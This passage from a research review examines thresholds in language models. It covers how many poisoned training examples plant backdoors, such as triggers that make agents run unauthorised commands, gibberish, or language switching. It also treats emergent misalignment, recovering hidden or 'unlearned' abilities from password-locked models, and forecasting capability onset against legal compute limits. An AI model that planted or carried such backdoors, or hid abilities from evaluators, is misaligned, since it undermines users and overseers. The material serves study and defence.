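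The exponent also combines two effects, because the larger models trained on more clean text. More clean text might dilute the poison, while larger models might learn from fewer examples, so the effects could cancel out. The extra runs with half and double the data help a little to separate them. At a fixed model size, the threshold stayed between 100 and 250 documents over a fourfold range of data. This limits the exponent for data to between −0.66 and 0.66, so the threshold could still grow as the square root of the dataset size.

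Studies that hold the data fixed suggest that larger models do need fewer examples. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted a backdoor in classifiers built on Qwen 2.5. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a sweep with three seeds per count showed an uneven rise in average success, from 31% with 15 poisoned examples to 73% with 20, 69% with 22 and 92% with 23. A coarser sweep with one seed suggested a more sudden jump, from 2% with 10 examples to 100% with 25. In the 7-billion-parameter model, five examples already gave 58%, and success reached its ceiling by 15. If reliable success takes about 23 examples at the smaller size and between 5 and 15 at the larger one, the number needed scales with model size raised to a power between about −1.0 and −0.3. Two sizes and one task are weak evidence for a scaling law, and adapter capacity also mattered. Lelle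 trained adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to a frozen model, and halving the capacity of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's adapter cut success with 25 examples from 100% to 53%.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found a similar trend in models trained from scratch. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned the models into agents by further training on clean data. The backdoor made an agent run an unauthorised command. For one type of trigger, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 13% of test prompts at the smallest size, 52% at the middle size and 93% at the largest, averaged over three seeds. With the same data, only the two larger sizes therefore reached a 50% target. On a single attempt, only the largest did, succeeding 51% of the time compared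 with 11% for the middle size.

### Does the number or the share of examples matter?

Adding clean training data lowers the share of poisoned examples without changing their number, so it would defend against a poisoning attack only if the share, rather than the number, determined whether the attack succeeded.

Souly and colleagues tested this most directly by continuing to train a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned, with the aim of making it switch from English to German. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often, whatever the poisoned share. But more poisoned examples were needed when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples used for a single update of the model. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned examples. If so,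 the number of examples is partly a proxy for the number of updates.

Their fine-tuning results also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples each time. If the necessary number varies as a power of dataset size, these results put the exponent between −0.13 and 0.13, a much narrower range than the results from training models from scratch allow. For Llama-3.1-8B, they fitted a formula in which the necessary number grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. By this formula, reaching 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000. They warn that many other formulas would fit equally well within the tested range.

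The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. When Souly and colleagues lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. A threshold reported without the learning rate could therefore be off by a factor of four or more for another training run.

A copying rate that stays flat as the dataset grows is weaker evidence of a constant threshold when the number of poisoned examples is far above that threshold. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on poisoning that makes a model repeat its private fine-tuning data almost word for word. With 100 poisoned examples, the copying rate stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% in one model, and between 6.0% and 6.3% in another, as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. But in a larger model, 50 poisoned examples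 worked as well as 100, so the effect may already have reached its ceiling. The threshold could then have doubled as the data grew without visibly changing the copying rate at 100 poisoned examples.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs of Qwen3-4B, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The planted behaviour was again an unauthorised command, and a run passed if the model issued it on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples passed, even when the poisoned share was close to half. Passes became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

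Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number matters rather than the share, partly because the pass rate did not rise steadily with the share. But the pass rate did rise overall, from 0 of 18 runs at shares below 15% to 21 of 24 at shares above 55%. The only drop, from 46% to 35% of runs, is small enough to be chance. Number and share largely rose together in this grid because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Runs with more clean data also trained for more steps. The failures at high shares are better evidence that a minimum number is necessary.

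That minimum is well below the number that gives reliable success. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs with different seeds had success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%, and only the last two passed. Their final training losses differed by at most 0.007, so a developer watching the loss could not have told the runs apart. Pallakonda and colleagues decline to estimate a pass rate for any single combination, because two passes in four runs are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 93%.

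The threshold changes if the model must also behave normally when the trigger is absent, which makes a backdoor harder to notice. Among the 63 runs that passed, whether the model met this second criterion depended more closely on the number of clean examples than on their share of the data. With 1,988 or more clean examples, 34 of 35 runs almost never misbehaved on ordinary requests, compared with 4 of 28 runs with fewer. When the same runs are split by share, 31 of 36 almost never misbehaved if clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, compared with 7 of 27 if they were outnumbered.

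Hu and colleagues ran each of the lower doses with only one seed, so these runs cannot settle the matter. With 50,000 poisoned documents and a second type of trigger, success in 32 attempts was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. As model size increased, the share of poisoned documents fell steadily and their number stayed the same, so neither explains the peak at 1.7 billion. The three main runs at that size reached only 0.3% to 9.4%, although they had about ten times as many poisoned documents, in a larger body of text.

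With 250 documents, none of Hu and colleagues' agents ran the command, whatever their size. This is compatible with the threshold of 100 to 250 documents for gibberish, because Hu and colleagues planted a more complicated behaviour. They also tested it after several further stages of clean training, whereas Souly and colleagues tested theirs as soon as the original training ended, and a behaviour that meets the criterion at one stage can fail it at the next.

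Adding clean data can even lower the number of poisoned examples needed. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request came from a user called Michael. After training on 5,000 of these lists, the model never answered Michael in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, it answered him in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English. Training longer on the 5,000 lists alone had no effect, and training on 100,000 Michael lists without ordinary ones led to German answers at most 4% of the time.

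Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. If every example has both the number task and the name Michael, the data doesn't show which one goes with German. Adding ordinary examples of the same task lets the model link German to the name. In datasets of 30,000 examples, success was zero with no Michael lists, peaked at 59% when they made up 30% of the data, and fell back to zero when they made up all of it. A search for the threshold therefore can't assume that more poison always helps.

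A minimum number of examples was still necessary. In another test, Gemma-3-4b trained on 600 outdated bird names mixed with 20,000 modern ones and then wrote like a person of the 19th century in 77% of its answers. With 100 outdated names in a dataset of the same total size, it did so in 8%. Contrast with clean examples is not always necessary, since one Gemma model learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones.

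Damage to a model's general quality has no such minimum. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, replaced part of the training text with corrupted text and found that perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of the corrupted share:

relative rise in perplexity ≈ C × (share)ᵃ

The share at which the rise reaches a limit L is then (L / C)^(1/a). For given values of C and a, this threshold depends only on the choice of L. The poisoned and clean models in each comparison were trained on the same total amount of text, so the number and share of poisoned examples changed together.

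Across the backdoor studies, the number of examples ranges from about two dozen to many thousands:

| Behaviour and study | Models | Success criterion | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification (Lelle) | 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned | Average success of 90% | About 23 |
| Switch to German (Souly and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | 80% success | 50 to 90 |
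| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Perplexity rises by more than 50 | 100 to 250 |
| Unauthorised command (Pallakonda and colleagues) | 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 90% success in at least one run | At least 750 |
| Unauthorised command after clean further training (Hu and colleagues) | 4 billion parameters, trained from scratch | 90% of prompts succeed within 32 attempts | More than 250, at most about 500,000 |

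These figures come from different tasks, models and training methods, so they can't be used to rank behaviours by difficulty, but they do show that the threshold is not 250 in every setting.

### When the format of the data sets the threshold

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. A model trained on risky financial advice, for instance, may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this behaviour appears and disappears. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At regular intervals they asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and answers below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence counted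 as misaligned.

In an experiment by Rao and colleagues, the number of examples needed to restore good behaviour apparently depended on the length of the answers as well as their content. Training on 40 examples of safe advice sharply reduced the model's misaligned answers, and a further round of risky advice did not bring them back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers rewrote the safe answers to a similar length, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

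This threshold is for removing misalignment, but the onset of misalignment also depends on format. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that rewriting requests for advice as coding tasks, or the reverse, significantly reduced misalignment even though the content stayed the same. If the same number of examples has a weaker effect in one format, it will usually take more examples in that format to reach a given level of misalignment.

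A behaviour may also have no natural point of onset. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) finds that misalignment usually rises with the logarithm of the improvement in training loss. When the rise is gradual, the threshold depends largely on the pass mark. The mixture of data matters too. Clarke and colleagues trained models on 970 examples each, varying how many showed an assistant exploiting flaws in how a task was graded, under a prompt that asked it to do so. When all 970 examples were of this kind, the model gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7% of the time, about as often as before training. When only a fifth were, the rate was 15.7%. With a pass mark of 10%, the model trained on 194 bad examples would count as misaligned, but the one trained on 970 would not.

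An experimenter can check for such effects by training a second model on harmless examples with the same length, layout and type of request. If its behaviour changes after the same number of examples, the bad content is not the cause.

### Bringing back a hidden or removed capability

Experimenters can also use the same measurement to check whether a model that fails a test really lacks the ability. They fine-tune the model on a growing number of examples and record how many it needs before it first passes. A very small number suggests that the model already had the ability.

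In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested this approach on models whose hidden abilities they knew. They trained models to perform well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. A few high-quality demonstrations without the password were often enough to recover the full ability. Training on one kind of task could also unlock others, even some with a different password. Reinforcement learning often worked even when the researchers had no demonstrations and could only score the model's answers. The researchers warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations, which could be a problem if a model's hidden abilities exceed its testers' own.

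How a model hides its ability affects the result. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues built models with a more robust lock. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the hidden ability without training, but on a programming task only fine-tuning did. A threshold of zero training examples on one task therefore doesn't guarantee a low threshold on another.

Researchers have used the same method to test "unlearning", which is training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) found that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that one leading unlearning method was supposed to remove. Those examples can't have taught the model the hazardous material, so the knowledge must have survived in its parameters.

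When the training examples cover the same subject as the test, it is harder to tell whether the model had retained the material or is learning it afresh. To address this, Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) divided the supposedly removed facts into two sets, chosen so that nobody could guess the second from the first. After fine-tuning on only the first set, the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the second.

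A low threshold is stronger evidence of a hidden ability when the same training rarely works on models that lack the ability. Suppose that ten examples produce good performance in 90% of models with a hidden ability and 2% of models without it. A success is then 45 times as likely if the ability was hidden, which would raise the probability of a hidden ability from 50% to 98%. With a much larger budget, the figures might be 99% and 90%, and a success would raise the probability from 50% to only 52%. These figures are invented, but an experimenter can estimate real ones by giving the same training to a model known to lack the ability.

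A threshold may also be small because the examples only taught the model the answer format, as in the MMLU experiments with different seeds. Telling the model exactly how to answer, before any fine-tuning, removes much of this problem.

Restoring knowledge takes far more data when it was removed before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. The models substantially resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by existing methods applied after training. The 300 million tokens are about 700 times as much text as the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor, though a single fixed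 response is much easier to learn than a body of knowledge.

If the target is an unfiltered model's performance, the filtered models have a censored threshold of more than 300 million tokens. This lower bound applies only to the training method used. In Clarke and colleagues' German experiment, for example, someone who trained Qwen3-8B only on the Michael lists might have reported a threshold of more than 100,000, although 5,000 were enough when the dataset also contained ordinary lists. A different learning rate or seed could also change the result, so a claim that a model resists fine-tuning is stronger when several teams have tried different methods and failed.

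The same caution applies when a small amount of training seems to remove a behaviour. Souly and colleagues took versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that switched to German after a trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, similar training with 2,000 examples brought the rate close to zero. The password-locked models show that a behaviour can be absent from ordinary tests and still be easy to recover. The next step would therefore be to count how many examples restore the backdoor, since needing only a handful would mean the training had mostly hidden it.

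A fine-tuning threshold measures only how hard it is to put knowledge back into the model's parameters. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models needed no training examples to use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

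## Can the training compute at which a capability appears be predicted?

Nobody can find the training-compute threshold of a frontier capability by bisection, because every test would mean training another very large model. Researchers have to predict the threshold instead. The easiest case is a capability that many existing models already have to some degree. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected the scores of about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark they estimated a capability boundary, the score that only the best 2% of models with a given amount of training compute exceed. The boundary is an S-shaped curve:

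boundary score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the compute, in floating-point operations, used to train the base model (the model before the further training that turns it into an assistant). y₀ is the score at very small budgets, L is the height of the rise, and a and β set the rise's position and steepness. The fit counts a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, to keep the curve near the top of the data.

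Zhang and colleagues did not use the highest score at each budget, because that score tends to rise as people train more models, even if the models get no better on average. A single odd result can also set the highest score. One model built on Llama-3.2-1B scored 83% on BBH, a set of mixed reasoning tasks, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%. The boundary is therefore a success criterion like those discussed earlier, but applied across models instead of seeds. A typical developer needs more compute than the boundary suggests, though an unusually good one may need less.

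At 10²⁴ operations, the fitted boundary is 83% on IFEval (which tests whether models follow instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 42% on GPQA. To test whether the boundary holds for later models, the researchers divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, the last three each one quarter long. They fitted the boundary to each period and checked it on the next. If it still held, 2% of the new models would exceed it. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR (a test of multi-step reasoning), the actual share was within two percentage points of that.

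This test is fairly easy because it covers predictions only one quarter ahead, and only for budgets that occur in both periods, so it involves no extrapolation to larger models. Averaged over six benchmarks, the predicted share of models above the curve was off by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. The researchers also tested about 2,400 models that were not on the leaderboard, some released a year after it closed. The old boundaries were still above the best new scores except in mathematics, but boundaries that were too high would also pass this check.

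### From a target score to a compute budget

Solving the equation for compute gives the threshold for a target score t:

log₁₀(compute) = (ln((t − y₀) / (y₀ + L − t)) − a) / β

Where the curve is flat, small errors in the fitted boundary cause large errors in the predicted threshold. The table shows how the threshold changes if the true boundary is slightly lower than the fitted one. It uses an invented boundary that rises from 10% to 70%, is halfway up at 10²³ operations and has β = 1.5.

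| Target | Compute needed according to the fit | If the true boundary is 1 point lower | If it is 2 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.1 times as much | 1.2 times as much |
| 60% | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 times as much | 1.5 times as much |
| 68% | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 3 times as much | No amount is enough |

A two-point error hardly matters for a target near the middle of the curve, but at 68% it determines whether a threshold exists. The curve is just as flat at the bottom, which makes onset hard to predict. With a target of 12%, the required compute would fall to a third if the true lower boundary were one point above the fitted one. Targets near the middle give the most reliable thresholds, but the capability is well established by the time a model reaches them.

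Mathematics was an exception. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the boundary kept rising, mainly at large compute budgets, so a high score took less and less compute. Zhang and colleagues also fitted boundaries by number of parameters and date. For models with 13 billion parameters, the boundary rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro figures are compatible with a stable boundary in compute, because developers now train small models on far more text, which takes more compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that models' parameter counts have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute.

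The exception may arise partly because the compute axis counts the training of the base model but not post-training, the later stages in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason. Base models score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5, so post-training must contribute much more to MATH Level 5 scores. In a smaller dataset with many closed frontier models, scores on MATH Level 5 did not tend to rise with training compute. A capability that depends mainly on post-training may have no useful threshold in base-model compute.

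### How fast the threshold falls

Developers need less compute to reach a given score than they did a few years ago because network designs, training methods and data have improved. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress. In an early estimate, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that matching the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, a fall of about 1.7-fold a year.

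For language models, the standard estimate of how fast the required compute falls comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their result as the required compute halving every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is equivalent to a 2.7-fold fall each year.

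Researchers find much faster falls in the compute required when they track the smallest training run that reaches each score. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tracked the smallest run that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for guessing. Among ten major developers, the compute for that run fell 50-fold between early 2023 and early 2025, or about sevenfold a year. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. The improvement shared by the whole field over roughly the same period was 7.5-fold.

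The difference between 50 and 8,000 is partly due to selection, as with the lowest token counts in AISI's data, because a longer list of models contains more extreme cases. Some small models are also distilled, meaning that they learn from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, whose training compute is usually not counted. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Someone without a teacher model would have needed more compute to train it.

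The estimated rate of progress can be absurdly high when there are few models at each score. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, it would be a 244-million-fold improvement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a separate trend at each of several scores, so it doesn't rely on any one pair of models. Its headline figure of 60× per year is an average weighted by the author's judgement of each trend. According to Epoch AI, the median trend is only 16× per year.

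Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, now thinks the rate is about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. He considers most of the evidence poor. His 2024 study assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given time, but Mertens and colleagues found differences of up to 61-fold between developers. Even among models from one developer, after adjusting for release date, the model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as compute-efficient as the one at the 10th.

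### Why there is no single rate

The threshold may fall at different speeds for easy and hard targets. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, with a range of compute budgets. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a moderate error at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so replacing LSTMs with transformers lowered the threshold far more for demanding targets than for easy ones. Ho and colleagues had considered such effects and judged them negligible.

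If the trend is extended to about 10²² operations, the budget of notable 2023 models, it implies that the change from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and amount of data cut it by another factor of 3.7, and all the other innovations in the calculation by only 2.6. Together these come to a reduction of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total could be as little as 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. The 3,360-fold figure is uncertain because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so it relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

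The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network processes each token. These models' advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as budgets increase, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, so the rate of progress measured against ordinary transformers is zero. Continued progress against a 2012 baseline therefore does not guarantee that developers will need less compute next year than they do today.

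Better data can lower thresholds at small scales too. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reported on models trained with up to 10¹⁹ operations, each combining a model design and a public dataset from 2019 to 2025. The experiment measured the smallest budget at which each combination reached a reference score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest dataset reduced this budget 12-fold, and the newest design reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, which is less than the 44-fold reduction expected from multiplying their separate effects. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap among design changes, whose separate measurements implied a 21.7-fold saving but which gave a 7.9-fold saving when combined.

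| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Easy language benchmarks, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 5 years |
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 4 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Error at predicting text, 2012–2023, extrapolated from small models | 2.1-fold | 3 years |
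| Ho and colleagues | Error at predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 2.3 years |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including post-training | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each capability level | 60-fold | 7 months |

The lower figures describe narrower kinds of progress. The podcast's experiment left out synthetic data (text written by other models), and neither it nor Gundlach and colleagues' work covered post-training. The highest figure describes how soon someone, possibly with help from an existing larger model, can match a known result with little compute. It is a reasonable measure of how quickly a dangerous capability could spread after its first appearance, but a poor guide to when a new capability will first appear. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to the amount of compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold between the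 best models at the start and end of their data.

### What this does to legal compute thresholds

Lawmakers use training compute to decide which models need closer scrutiny, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must notify the European Commission. The limit is fixed unless amended, while the compute needed for any given capability falls over time.

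Suppose a worrying capability required 10²⁵ operations in mid-2023. Three years later it would require about 10²⁴ if thresholds fall 2.1-fold a year, and 10²² if they fall tenfold. In either case a developer could build a model with that capability while staying well below the compute limit. Differences in efficiency between models make this problem worse. If efficiency is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale around the typical model, the 41-fold range that Mertens and colleagues found means that one model in ten needs less than about a sixth of the typical compute. A limit meant to catch nearly all dangerous models therefore has to be low enough to catch the most efficient ones.

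A fixed limit also catches more models as the largest training runs grow. Compute in these runs has been growing about fivefold a year and has probably passed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's limit within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the limit, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Raising it would reduce the number of models to check, but would also let more models with the capabilities that worried lawmakers in 2023 escape scrutiny.

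Compute figures also depend on what is counted. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that most published estimates count only the final run that trains the base model. The AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. A capability boundary fitted to base-model compute therefore can't be converted directly into a limit under the Act. The article recommends using compute only as an initial filter that triggers evaluations, and including a way to update the limit.

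A developer below the limit can also make up for missing training compute by letting the model use more tokens. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off at some number of tokens in every period he examined, which suggests that extra tokens help only up to a point. They may also help less on hard tasks. He compared two models that OpenAI released together, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a benchmark for agents that use tools.

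According to *The Closing Window* (2026), if thresholds keep falling, governments will have to keep lowering the limit on compute, and developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If one consumer graphics card were enough, such limits would probably stop working. Gundlach and colleagues' results offer some hope that a strict limit would delay this, because if large savings appear only at large scale, keeping training runs small would also slow the fall in thresholds. But the podcast's 12-fold saving from better data came from small runs, which a strict limit would still allow.

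### Predicting onset from smaller models

A capability boundary is of little use if every existing model still scores at chance, because the data contain no rise to fit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) address this by fine-tuning models on examples of the task, which lets weaker models succeed at it. With more examples, the onset of success moves to even weaker models. They measure how the onset moves as they reduce the number of examples, then extrapolate to the case where the model sees only a few examples in its prompt.

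They describe a model's strength by its loss, the average error at predicting the next token of ordinary text, which falls as training compute increases. Their formula for the task score is flat until the loss falls to an onset value E, then rises in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

The onset value depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Fitting both formulas together gives k, α and C. Setting D to the number of examples in the prompt then gives the predicted onset without fine-tuning. E(D) is in effect a threshold scaling curve that links training compute and fine-tuning data. The curve depends most on the smallest datasets that still produce a visible rise, often a few hundred examples.

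Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the formulas to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance when merely prompted. They then compared the predictions with the onset in the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true onset, a nat being the unit in which they measured loss. They next removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked:

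| Benchmark | Content | How far ahead the prediction worked, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Grammatical acceptability | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

On the last two benchmarks, guessing that the ability would appear after one more doubling of compute would have worked about as well at that distance. The GSM8K figure is somewhat lucky, because one prediction made from an intermediate set of checkpoints narrowly missed the 0.1-nat limit. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a factor of four in compute gives about ten months' warning, and a factor of two gives about five.

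The permitted error of 0.1 nats can also mean a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues applied their method to APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which all the LLaMA 2 models scored close to zero. They predicted the onset at 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, 0.1 nats corresponds to a nearly threefold difference in model size. Nobody could check the forecast, because Meta did not train a LLaMA 2 model that large.

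The method's formulas did correctly predict from small models that a second OpenLLaMA family, which had the same design but different training data, would reach the onset on MMLU before the first. A developer could use such a prediction to choose between datasets without knowing exactly when the ability will appear.

Snell and colleagues note that their method predicts across a factor of about four in training compute, while OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities across a factor of 1,000. OpenAI's forecast concerned tasks on which smaller models already had some success, and it is much easier to predict how a visible improvement will continue than when one will start. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may shift the onset less for agents, which must combine many skills. Many of the dangerous capabilities that regulators worry about belong to agents. The paper's other warning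 is that the same loss may not imply the same abilities in a distilled model or one with a different design.

### Forecasting within a training run

A developer can also watch a single model during training for internal changes that come before a capability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this with induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. For example, a model that has read "A B" should predict "B" when it reaches "A" again. Transformers first develop an attention head that attends to the previous token and records that "B" followed "A". A later head can then use this record to predict "B". Howe forecasts induction when the strength of the previous-token head passes a fixed level.

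He trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings and different seeds. He counted induction as present once repetition lowered a model's error by at least 2 nats at two checks in a row. The models reached that point after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. Their alarms went off in almost exactly the order in which they acquired the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The median alarm came 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training needed to reach it.

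A rule based on the model's overall training loss ranked the seeds equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, so it mostly detected the change as it happened. The early alarm also predicted the time of the change fairly precisely. Howe used 15 seeds to set a 300-step interval, which contained the true time for all of the other 15. The times varied by only 1,750 steps across the whole group, so a constant forecast at the middle of that range would never have been off by more than 875 steps. The alarm's interval is about six times narrower than that range.

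Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tried it on new runs. In ten runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, the ability appeared within the predicted interval every time. With a new artificial language, it did so in nine runs out of ten. But the fixed delay of 975 steps failed as a general rule, because halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay. Across 80 runs, the alarm consistently came about 84% of the way to the ability, so he replaced the fixed delay with a multiple:

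time of onset ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

For an alarm at step 10,000, this predicts onset near step 11,900, with a full interval of 11,100 to 13,600. The new rule succeeded in all five runs of another blind test, which used a learning rate that Howe had not used before. This result is encouraging, but the true success rate could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence.

A useful alarm must also not go off when a model will not acquire the ability. To check this, Howe trained models that could not acquire induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of these 15 runs. He then designed a language in which looking at the previous token helps with ordinary prediction, so that models develop the head that does this whether or not they can learn induction. With this language, the alarm went off falsely in all ten runs where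 he had blocked induction.

The improved alarm requires both a strong previous-token head and some early improvement on repeated text at the same check. It produced no false alarms in the ten blocked runs and ranked ten successful runs perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Early improvement alone gave a premature signal in two of the successful runs. Howe counts no false alarms in 33 blocked runs for the properly combined rule, which puts the true false-alarm rate below about 9% with 95% confidence.

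An indicator can also seem to work for the wrong reason. In earlier experiments on small networks that suddenly begin to generalise long after memorising their training data, one of Howe's indicators seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning, but it raised false alarms on new runs. It had mostly been detecting his own changes to the training procedure.

Larger public models show the same order of events. In five series of checkpoints from Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the previous-token head had formed by about 1 billion training tokens and induction had appeared by about 2 billion. Two generations of OLMo, another open model family, also developed the head first. Howe argues that public models can't test forecasts for individual seeds, because each series he used has only one run per configuration. Baherwani and colleagues studied ten Pythia runs per size, which might allow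 that test, at least where the checkpoints are close enough together. The runs that never learned the skill could also reveal false alarms.

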